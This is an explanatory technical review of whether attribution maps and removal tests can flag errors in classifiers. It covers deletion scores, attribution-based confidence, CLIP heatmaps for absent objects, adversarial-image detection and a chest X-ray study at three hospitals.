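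In an example with invented probabilities, the classifier gives the husky photograph a "wolf" score of 0.9. Covering the two snow patches and then the two dog patches, one at a time, lowers the score to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area under the curve of 0.35. Covering the dog patches first gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and an area of 0.65. A smaller area is better, so the map that highlights the snow ranks higher, as it should, because the classifier relies on the snow.

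The deletion test has known weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues mention a function that gives the same output if either of two inputs is present. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so the test treats whichever it deletes first as useless. A half-deleted photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how it handled the original. The area under the deletion curve tends to be smaller when the model starts out less confident, so one should compare each map with a random deletion order for the same model and images.

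Tomsett and colleagues asked whether such scores are reliable in the sense that psychologists use for questionnaires. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector. One of their metrics was the average drop in the output over $L$ deletion steps:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

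Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k deletions and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. The other metric altered one pixel at a time and correlated the resulting changes in the output with the pixels' attribution scores. The experiments varied whether the most or the least relevant pixels were deleted first, and whether a deleted pixel was replaced with the dataset's average colour or a random one.

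For every image, each metric ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's α measures how consistent these rankings are across images, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics varied widely between images, could be statistically unreliable for single maps, and depended on details such as the replacement colour. Different metrics also didn't seem to measure the same thing. This is a serious problem for error detection, because someone deciding whether to trust a flag needs to know whether that particular map is faithful, and a method's average faithfulness over thousands of images doesn't establish that.

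In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes a check for single images. It hides random sets of patches thousands of times, records how much the confidence and the map each change, and correlates the two patch by patch. In a photograph of a deer, the prediction was most sensitive to the head and the front of the body, while the maps from integrated gradients and Grad-CAM were also highly sensitive to the upper background. Like deletion, this check depends on how the model handles damaged images. It also needs a new map for every damaged image, so it takes far more computation than the confidence baseline.

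### One test, four architectures

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied the deletion test to classifiers that sort silicon wafers by their pattern of failed chips. It compared two convolutional networks (ResNet18 with an attention module, and DenseNet121) with two transformers (ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny), using the attribution method that seemed most natural for each. It used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers, for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three.

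On the 140 test images that all four models classified correctly, the deletion score (lower is more faithful) was 0.216 for ViT-Tiny, 0.45 for Swin-Tiny and between 0.50 and 0.55 for the two convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny had the most faithful maps by this measure, although its predictions were the least accurate overall. Deleting pixels in random order gave similar scores for ViT-Tiny (0.480) and the convolutional networks (0.498 and 0.508), so low starting confidence doesn't explain the gap. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as the random order.

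The problem was visible in the ResNet18 heatmaps, which had a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner of the wafer whatever the defect. Location agreement computed from such maps would be high for defects in the upper left and low for all others. A detector built on it would flag wafers by where the defect lies, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

The difference depends more on how the model and method are paired than on the architecture. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its deletion score (lower is better) rose to 0.492, about as bad as a random deletion order. They also tried RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence under each, and all four models scored low. The table shows deletion scores for 198 images. "Usual method" means rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other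 three models.

| Model | Usual method, deleted pixels set to zero | Usual method, deleted pixels blurred | RISE, deleted pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Blurring the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero removed ViT-Tiny's advantage and put ResNet18 first. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the better choice for wafers because it represents background, while blurring a small cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. Their argument is reasonable for wafers, but most photographs have no equivalent background value. RISE has an advantage in the last column because it finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and the test deletes pixels the same way.

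The ranking reversed on photographs of manufactured goods, where rollout for ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score of the usual methods (0.770) and Grad-CAM for ResNet18 had the best (0.413). People had outlined the real defects in these photographs, and ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the outlines, with an IoU of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the other three models. A detector based on location agreement would therefore have looked best on the maps that, by the deletion test, least reflected what the model used.

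### Maps of objects that are not there

Vision-language models can produce a heatmap for any phrase, including the name of something absent from the picture. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a phrase by comparing their vectors, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Given a photograph of a horse and a dog, standard methods also produced a convincing heatmap for "sheep".

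One study used 4,276 photographs with outlined objects to compare attribution maps for the object in the picture with maps for an absent one. With the LeGrad method on CLIP, the map's average overlap with the object (intersection over union, IoU) was 59% for the right name and 41% for the wrong name. With CheferCAM on SigLIP, it was 38% and 37%, so the name hardly affected where the map fell. The AUROC for ranking present objects above absent ones by their attributions ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 across nine combinations of model and method.

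Their explanation is that the vectors for different names overlap. Let A be the object in the picture, B the absent one, and θ the angle between the vectors for their names. The vector for B then has a part that points along A and a remainder at right angles to it. If the map depends linearly on the phrase's vector, it splits in the same way:

$$V_B=\cos\theta\;V_A+V_{B\perp A}$$

The map for "sheep" therefore contains a scaled copy of the map for "dog". Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine between two names' vectors was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so every pair shares some copy. The copy may not dominate the map, however. At a cosine of 0.59, the component perpendicular to the other name's vector has 81% of the full vector's length, and its map may cancel or outweigh the copy.

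Bilgiç and colleagues remove the overlap by subtracting from the phrase's vector everything it shares with a list of related concepts. This raised the average AUROC over the nine combinations from 0.71 to 0.76. They regard the original maps as hallucinated explanations, but one could also argue that the maps are faithful. If CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a fairly high score for "sheep" because both are four-legged animals, then the dog did produce the score. The map made after subtraction would then show something different, the evidence for a sheep in particular, much as a contrastive map shows the evidence for one answer over another.

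Either way, a heatmap concentrated on an object is poor evidence that the named object is in the image. A check based only on that concentration would accept the sheep heatmap. The experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen with a model's own mistakes, because the researchers chose which absent objects to name, and captioning models don't produce invented objects the same way.

### Altering the map while the output stays the same

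A gradient map describes how a model's output probabilities would change if the input changed slightly. Many different patterns of change are compatible with the same probabilities, so someone can alter the map without changing the output. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that demonstrates such attacks on attribution methods.

An attacker could use this to make a wrong output look well founded, or to give a reviewer many false alarms. If the probabilities stayed the same, confidence would not reveal the tampering. The result matters less for ordinary mistakes, where nobody is trying to deceive the detector. But it shows that a good match between map and output does not depend on the output alone. The classifier in the previous section also showed this, because its training made its heatmaps more reasonable without making it noticeably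 more accurate.

### When maps disagree

If no single map can be trusted, one might compare several and flag the outputs where they differ. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad ran several attribution methods on one ResNet-50 classifier and found that Grad-CAM and LIME maps often had an IoU below 0.4 with each other. On a standard set of photographs, the average IoU between the map and the object's outline also varied by method, from 0.70 for Grad-CAM to 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for a version of SHAP. A rule that flags any IoU below 0.5 would pass the typical Grad-CAM map and flag the typical SHAP map, although the model and the photographs were the same.

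Setting a separate threshold for each method would solve that problem, but it would not help if the methods rank the outputs differently, which does happen. When attention weights and relevance propagation were applied to the same machine translations, one linked invented text to more reliance on the source, and the other to less.

Somani and Prasad treat agreement between attribution methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that the maps are right. Their caution seems justified, since two methods that both trace edges will agree for any model. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two methods can follow different but defensible axioms, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do.

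Maps can also differ because the models differ, even when their predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, then compared their SHAP scores on the cases where all five predicted the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, one tree-based model's high-risk predictions depended mainly on prior convictions, while the logistic regression's depended mainly on age.

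The maps disagree partly because the two models combine features differently. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average, $w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$, regardless of the other features. A tree can learn that experience counts for more when education is high, and its scores reflect that combination. Each map can therefore be faithful to its own model even when the two disagree.

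Thackshanaramana turns this into a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation over all pairs of the k models:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_{M_i}(x),\varphi_{M_j}(x)\big)$$

To test the score, R, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and compared the fifth model's explanation with theirs. The fifth explanation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5. The score therefore predicts whether another model's explanation would be similar, which is useful for someone who has to tell a defendant why a program rated them high-risk.

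R does not predict whether the rating is correct. Five models trained on the same biased dataset can make the same wrong prediction with the same attributions, and R will be high. The design also excludes cases where the models disagree, which are the most likely to reveal errors. The five models agreed on 68.3% of the test cases on average, and in the rest at least one of them must have been wrong, because there were only two possible labels. Anyone with five models can find those cases by comparing predictions, without computing attributions. To justify the extra computation as an error detector, R would have to identify wrong outputs among the cases where the models agree, and the validation didn't test that.

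### What better maps can and cannot improve

A simple model shows how much an unfaithful map costs. Suppose that perfectly faithful maps would give wrong outputs a mismatch score that is on average δ standard deviations higher than that of right outputs, with both groups normally distributed and equally spread out. Suppose also that the attribution method adds random noise with n times the variance of the faithful scores within each group. Then

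$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(1+n)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.95, faithful maps reach an AUROC of 0.75. Noise with the same variance as the faithful scores lowers it to 0.68, and three times as much noise lowers it to 0.63. A modest signal can thus survive fairly poor maps, but it may no longer add anything useful to the model's confidence.

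Errors in real maps can be systematic, like the blob in the corner of the wafer. Faithfulness scores can also differ between right and wrong predictions, in which case the errors in the map are related to the prediction errors. This might even help the detector, but a flag would no longer show that the model had used the wrong evidence.

If δ is zero, the AUROC is 0.5 even with perfectly faithful maps. δ is nearly zero for the digit classifier that relied on a coloured square. A better attribution method can reduce n, but δ depends on whether the model uses different evidence when it is wrong.

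## Does removing the highlighted region expose unreliable classifications?

One test is to cover the region that an attribution map highlights and run the model again. This needs neither a reference location nor the right answer, which makes it attractive for flagging errors in ordinary use. But a changed answer is hard to interpret, because researchers have taken it both as a sign of a reliable classification and as a sign of an unreliable one.

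### The attribution-based confidence metric

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, based a confidence score on removing high-attribution features. One of their examples is a photograph of a yawl, a two-masted sailing boat. The classifier still answered "yawl" when they masked the pixels with the highest attribution. They then added an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make classifiers answer "banana", and the classifier did. But in many copies with the influential pixels masked, the answer returned to "yawl". Jha and colleagues observe that wrong answers on manipulated or unfamiliar images often depend on a few influential features, so altering those features should expose the errors.

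The method uses attributions to choose which pixels to alter because a photograph has too many to explore at random. In the ImageNet examples, a few features had most of the attribution, and altering the others rarely changes the label. Concentrating on the influential features finds label changes sooner and gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how stable the label is.

Ideally, the method would pick each feature in proportion to the output's sensitivity to it. Jha and colleagues estimate this sensitivity by dividing the attribution $A_j$ by the feature's value $x_j$, based on two assumptions. One is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy. The other is that the linear part of the model dominates the attributions. With zero as the neutral input, integrated gradients give

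$$A_j(x)=x_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,\qquad \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j}=\frac{A_j}{x_j}+x_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In a linear model the last term is zero, which leaves $A_j/x_j$. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Run the model, note the predicted label and compute the attributions for it.
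2. Give each feature the probability $P_j=\dfrac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$.
3. Make S altered copies of the input, resetting feature j to its neutral value with probability $P_j$.
4. Report the share of copies that keep the original label.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a referee questioned the derivation. Integrated gradients are designed to credit features whose gradient has fallen to zero, so their scores cannot also measure local sensitivity. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ratio is ½, but a small change in x has no effect. The referee later decided that the method didn't need the theorem, since most people would accept that unimportant features rarely change the answer. The ratio is also the average slope between the feature's neutral and actual values, which is arguably more relevant than the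 local slope when the algorithm resets a feature completely.

Dividing by the feature's value is harder to defend. If a linear model gives equal weight to a bright pixel of value 1 and a dim pixel of value 0.1, the algorithm picks them equally often, although resetting the dim one changes the output only a tenth as much. The referee also objected to using zero as the neutral value because it gives black pixels no attribution. Resetting a black pixel to zero has no effect anyway, so the metric cannot test whether an answer depends on a dark region.

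### What the score measures

In an invented example, two models each take three features, a, b and c, and answer "yes" if their score is above 0. All three features equal 1 in the original input. Each altered copy of the input has one feature reset to its neutral value, 0.

| | Lopsided model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3a + b + c − 2.5 | (5/3)(a + b + c) − 2.5 |
| Score for the original input | 2.5 | 2.5 |
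| Attributions of a, b and c | 3, 1, 1 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |
| Chance of resetting a, b and c | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Score after resetting a, b or c | −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 |
| Attribution-based confidence | 0.4 | 1 |

Both models start at 2.5, so a confidence baseline gives their answers the same score. The metric distinguishes them because the lopsided model depends mainly on feature a, while the even model can lose any one feature and still answer "yes".

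The metric measures how widely the support for an answer is spread, not whether "yes" is correct. Feature a might be a decisive symptom that a good doctor would also rely on, and the even model's three features might be patches of snow. In the previous section's husky example, covering one snow patch lowered the "wolf" score from 0.9 to 0.6. If the two snow patches matter equally and the only labels are wolf and husky, covering either one leaves "wolf" ahead, so the wrong label gets a perfect score of 1.

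The result also depends on how many features are reset. If two are reset in each copy, the even model's score always falls to −0.83, so its confidence is 0. The lopsided model keeps its answer only if feature a is not reset, which happens in 10% of copies when both draws use the same weights. Its confidence is therefore 0.1, which reverses the ranking of the two models. The probabilities in the published algorithm add up to 1, so it resets one feature per copy on average. That would seldom change the label of a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, but the paper's illustrations mask as much as the top 4%.

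### Results on shifted and manipulated images

Jha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tested it on clothing from FashionMNIST and letters from notMNIST, which it could not classify correctly. The metric was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. Rejecting every image below 0.85 would therefore catch about four fifths of the clothing and three quarters of the letters, but also 30% of the digits, most of which the network presumably classified correctly. When they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, the metric fell along with the accuracy.

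The tests also included ImageNet photographs altered by four digital attacks or by visible patches, such as a toaster or a baseball. The digital attacks change pixels too slightly for people to notice. Most of the manipulated images got low scores. The choice of attribution method mattered somewhat. On the clothing and letter images, a method based on Shapley values did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients.

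These experiments mainly compare one set of images with another, so they don't show how well the metric separates right from wrong answers on ordinary images. The referee asked for an AUROC for identifying misclassified examples, which would measure this, and for a comparison with Platt scaling, which uses labelled data to correct a model's probabilities. Platt scaling also lowered the confidence for unfamiliar images, and the referee could not tell whether the new metric did better. The new metric's main advantage is that it needs no labelled data, but the referee pointed out that most developers have some.

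Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) considered the metric as a possible monitor in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. They note that it depends on accurate attributions, which someone would have to justify. They also doubt that it would catch an unfamiliar input in a region where the model's answer is stable, or one with the same predicted label as the neutral input. This second case is a risk in inspection and screening. If a model labels a blank image "no defect", resetting features tends to push every input towards "no defect", so an image with a missed defect could easily keep that label and receive a score close to 1.

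### The same change, read in opposite ways

Jha and colleagues take a label that changes on removal as a reason to distrust the answer, but in a deletion test the same change is a reason to trust the map. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats a lower deletion score as better, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) prefers maps that produce a faster drop in confidence. *Finer-CAM* (2025) subtracts the drop for the most similar class from the drop for the predicted one, so that evidence shared by the two classes doesn't count, and treats a larger difference as better.

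The deletion test favours the lopsided model, while attribution-based confidence favours the even one. When the models' scores are converted to probabilities with the logistic function and features are deleted in order of attribution, the area under the deletion curve is 0.35 for the lopsided model and 0.50 for the even one, where lower is better. Both attribution maps are exactly right because the models are linear.

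The two readings are compatible because the deletion test evaluates the map, while attribution-based confidence evaluates the answer. But a detector that treats high removal agreement as a sign of a correct output may rank outputs in the opposite order to attribution-based confidence. If the order is exactly reversed, an AUROC of 0.7 for one means 0.3 for the other. Removing keywords from questions to a language model raises the same ambiguity.

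The two readings can also agree but rank outputs no differently from the original probability, which requires no removal. Suppose that, in a task with two labels, removal lowers one output's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and another's from 0.55 to 0.45. The first output has the larger drop, so its removal agreement is better. It also keeps its label, so it is more stable. Both readings rank it above the second, as does the original probability.

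### Detecting attacks from the spread of the scores

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) mask one pixel value at a time and take the fall in the predicted label's probability as that pixel's attribution. They then measure how much the attributions vary, using the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). On small photographs, this range was usually larger for adversarial images, which an attacker has changed imperceptibly to cause a wrong answer, than for the originals. The researchers suggest that attacks push images into unstable regions near the boundary between labels. A large effect of removal is therefore a warning sign here, as it is for Jha and colleagues. The interquartile range is a measure of map shape, so the method doesn't check where the highlighted pixels are.

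The full method also measures the spread for neurons in the network's middle layers, because these may still reflect uncertainty when the final output does not. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals combines the measurements. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet classifier, it separated new adversarial images from their originals with an AUROC between 0.981 and 0.999 for six kinds of attack. For one standard attack, it caught 86% of the adversarial images while flagging 1% of the originals. At those rates, about 99% of the alarms would be correct if half the images were adversarial, but only about 8% would be if one in a thousand were.

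The AUROC fell to 0.84 when the attacks produced a mixture of confidence levels and to 0.71 when they only just changed the label. The three rival detectors did worse, scoring at most 0.65 in either case. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of the output's attributions works less well when confidence varies, which is why they added the middle layers.

The output's spread partly reflects the model's confidence. For a logistic output with probability p, a small change in the underlying score changes the probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same change in score therefore produces attributions about 25 times larger when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) than when p = 0.99. Yang and colleagues compared their method with other attack detectors, but not with the output probability alone.

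They also made all their adversarial images from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and used the same photographs as the harmless examples. The test therefore contained no ordinary mistakes, so a high AUROC for detecting attacks is little evidence that the method would catch them. Kalita and Singh (2026) note in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

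### A striking gap on heartbeats

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) reports a result that appears to strongly support using removal to find errors. The researchers trained two identical networks to recognise heartbeats that indicate a risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. One network received a plain black trace of each beat, and the other received the same trace with part of the area beneath it filled in, in colours that reflect a clinical risk chart. The researchers then applied both networks to recordings from people with epilepsy. Of 125 at-risk beats at the first visit, the colour model flagged 85 and the plain model flagged 23.

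For each at-risk beat, Hutchinson and colleagues altered the regions the map highlighted and measured the fall in predicted risk. Under the deletion reading they used, a larger fall meant a more faithful map. For the colour model with Guided Backprop maps, the median fall was 0.698 for the beats it flagged correctly and −0.092 for those it missed. A negative value means the alteration raised the predicted risk. Other gradient-based methods gave similar gaps.

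Faithfulness also tracked predicted risk, with a rank correlation between 0.91 and 0.96 depending on the attribution method, so these medians don't by themselves show that an unfaithful map helps identify missed beats. As with any removal score, the starting value limits the drop. For example, if removal always left a predicted risk of 0.1, beats that started at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 would have faithfulness scores of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.05. Those scores would rank the beats in the same order as predicted risk, even though the map had added nothing.

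The choice of beats makes the confounding worse. Hutchinson and colleagues computed explanations only for beats that were truly at risk, so a "correct" answer was one with a predicted risk above the threshold of 0.5. Among these beats, the predicted risk separates correct from missed perfectly, so no map-based score could improve on it. A negative score is also ambiguous for a missed beat. If the map shows what led the model to predict "not at risk", removing that evidence should raise the predicted risk, and a faithful map would get a negative score and look unfaithful.

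In a clinic, nobody knows in advance which beats are at risk. At the first visit, the colour model classified about 7,150 beats as safe, and only 40 of them were at risk. If faithfulness also rises with predicted risk in beats that are not at risk, most of those classified as safe will have low scores, and a rule that flags low faithfulness will flag thousands of correct classifications along with the 40 errors. The model also classified 983 safe beats as at risk. Their predicted risk was high, so their maps would probably score as faithful and the rule would miss these errors.

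Hutchinson and colleagues recognised the problem when comparing the two models. Across all 125 at-risk beats, the colour model's maps were much more faithful, with a median score of 0.617 for Guided Backprop against −0.116 for the plain model. On the 20 beats that both models classified correctly, this advantage disappeared, and for three attribution methods it reversed. They concluded that much of the difference came from the colour model detecting more at-risk beats. The 125 beats came from only 17 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a larger sample would not remove the confounding.

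### Comparing outputs with equal confidence

Testing whether removal adds information beyond confidence requires comparing right and wrong outputs that started with the same confidence. Kalita and Singh made this comparison for a related test. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur and faint noise, and recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. They didn't use attribution maps to choose the changes, but part of their argument applies to any alteration, including removal.

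Let γ be the gap between the model's two highest class scores, before it converts them into probabilities, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the class scores after the alteration. The label can change only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

because a rival class has to make up the whole gap, and two scores together cannot move towards each other by more than √2 times the length of Δ. The original output already contains γ. A changed label therefore adds information about errors only if wrong answers tend to shift by different amounts from right answers with the same original scores.

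Removing the highlighted region hardly exposed unreliable classifications of ordinary images. Kalita and Singh divided the images into ten groups by γ and tested whether the size of the shift separated right from wrong answers within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the model's highest probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.876. A score combining label survival and confidence change reached 0.819, and label survival alone reached 0.700. Kalita and Singh conclude that "stability is mostly a re-expression of confidence". Measuring stability also takes seven runs of the model instead of one.

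This result doesn't rule out attribution-based confidence, which removes the most influential features instead of making mild changes throughout the image. That metric was 0.4 for the lopsided model and 1 for the even one, although both had the same gap, so it can carry information that the output lacks. *RAT* (2025) gives some reason to think that such information can be useful. It reports that the robust radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters the label, beat the usual confidence score on many error-detection benchmarks. This radius is 0.75 for the lopsided model and 0.87 for the even one, so it is also higher when support is widely spread. But the smallest change that alters the label differs from removing the top of an attribution map, so the benefit may not carry over.

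Kalita and Singh found that stability did help when something had corrupted the model's confidence. On images with added noise, their combined score beat the gap γ by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blur was the most useful change, because it removes some of the noise that caused the mistake. Most of the benefit depended on having labelled examples of similar noise. Adding stability measurements to a detector trained only on clean images improved it by just 0.009. For weak adversarial attacks, the combined score separated clean from manipulated images with an AUROC of 0.83. The model's probability scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacks made the model very confident in the wrong label.

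Similarly, the banana patch on the yawl makes the classifier confidently wrong, and because the patch occupies one part of the picture, masking the influential pixels can remove the cause of the error. Snow behind a husky can also make a classifier confidently answer "wolf", but the snow fills the background, so masking a small part of it may not change the prediction.

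## Can heatmaps predict the errors of image classifiers and driving systems?

Checking whether a heatmap highlights the right place requires a reference location, which is usually missing in ordinary use. Chest X-rays and road scenes are partial exceptions because their layout hardly varies. Software can outline the lungs and heart on an X-ray, and the road fills about the same part of every picture from a car's front camera. Heatmaps should therefore have a good chance of flagging errors on these tasks.

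### A test at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help detect individual errors on chest X-rays once the model's confidence is known. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same centre, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, was present, with up to 12 findings per X-ray. The NIH labels came from text mining of radiology reports, while panels of three to five radiologists agreed on the labels for the other hospitals.

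The main analysis covered findings that a network reported as present. Between 47% and 66% of these were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

Chapagai and colleagues summarised each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and a map concentrated on the chest scores higher. A program that outlines the lungs and heart defined the chest region. This region contained nearly everything that radiologists had marked as a real finding, so attribution outside it is hard to justify. Chapagai and colleagues describe enrichment as a measure of concentration, but unlike entropy, it depends on where the attribution falls. This makes it a form of location agreement with a very broad reference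 region.

The confidence baseline was a logistic regression that combined two measures to detect errors. The first was the margin, the distance between the network's score and its threshold for reporting the finding. The second was how closely the network's predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. Another regression added enrichment to these measures. Chapagai and colleagues fitted both regressions on half of the NIH test patients and compared them on the other half and at the other hospitals. The table gives results for Grad-CAM maps, with low enrichment as the warning sign.

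| Network and hospital | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change in AUROC from adding enrichment to confidence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | +0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 (−0.000 to 0.010) |
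| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

Enrichment was close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where its AUROC was still below the margin's 0.685. The margin was not a strong detector either, with an AUROC between about 0.61 and 0.69, but it was useful. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's reported findings with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong ones in Hanoi from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50% in Hanoi and raised it slightly at NIH, from 64% to 65%.

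The choice of attribution method doesn't explain these results. LIME and SHAP maps for a sample of the X-rays gave a similar pattern: DenseNet-121's scores rose from chance or slightly below it at NIH to 0.60 and 0.56 in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps also passed the randomisation test.

### How much the result rules out

A small study can miss a real gain, but the intervals here are narrow enough to limit how large a missed gain could be. The highest upper end among the six is 0.0104, so Chapagai and colleagues exclude a gain above 0.011 for a detector calibrated before the move to a new hospital. A gain of that size would put roughly one more pair of findings in a hundred in the correct order.

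They also refitted the detectors with labels from each hospital, in case enrichment was useful but needed a different weight. The largest gain for reported findings was 0.009, for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024, so refitting could add at most 0.024.

That second limit doesn't apply to findings that the networks missed. When a network classified a finding as absent, wrong decisions had more attribution in the chest than correct ones. A high score was therefore the warning sign, the opposite of what someone looking for a misplaced heatmap would expect. These errors were typically near misses, in which the network had detected real evidence but not enough to cross its threshold. The margin already reflects most of this, and adding enrichment to the detector fitted at NIH improved detection by less than 0.01. After local refitting, however, enrichment improved the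 detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

Hospitals that have labelled cases may get more from them by choosing a new detection threshold, which doesn't require a heatmap. With the thresholds chosen at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a new threshold would recover many of the cases it missed.

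### Why the relation reversed

Among NIH findings that DenseNet-121 predicted with the same confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight. In the Hanoi data, predictions with more concentrated maps were right more often, so the weight had the wrong sign and made the detector worse.

Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment barely separated right predictions from wrong ones, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. An invented example shows how the mix alone can produce a reversal. At each of two hospitals, a network reports 100 enlarged hearts and 100 cases of thickened lung lining. The heart maps always stay inside the chest, and the lining maps always spill over its edge. At hospital A, 30 of the heart findings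 and 50 of the lining findings are right, compared with 60 and 30 at hospital B. As a sign of error, low enrichment then has an AUROC of 0.40 at hospital A and 0.65 at hospital B, even though the maps for each finding are all alike and cannot separate its right cases from its wrong ones.

The map contained information separate from the model's confidence, but that information had little to do with errors. For DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM map comes from the same quantities as the score, and before negative values are dropped, its sum is proportional to the score minus a constant. But enrichment divides by the map's total, so it reflects only where the attribution lies. For reported findings, its correlation with the margin was at most 0.15 in absolute value. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive rests on strong apparent evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest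 just as it does for a true positive.

### What a stricter check might find

The study summarized each map with only one score, which was lenient. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's maps for reported findings scored below 1, so almost all would pass a check for attribution outside the chest. A map can score just as well when it highlights the wrong lung. For some findings, the score could use a smaller region without needing a radiologist, such as the heart alone for an enlarged heart. Chapagai and colleagues also mention disagreement between attribution methods as an untested signal. They didn't try attribution methods designed for transformers, although Grad-CAM was a poor fit for ViT-B/16.

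One of their side results is slightly encouraging. At Stanford, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell on the radiologists' outline for 69% of the outlined findings that the network detected, compared with 54% of all outlined findings. ViT-B/16 showed the opposite pattern, with 15% for detected findings and 37% for all outlined findings. In any case, a deployed system would not have the outlines to compare the map against.

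The noisy NIH labels may also have hidden a relationship. Some findings counted as wrong there are probably real but were left out of the reports, and their maps would look like those of correct findings. But the other two hospitals had better labels, and enrichment added nothing there either.

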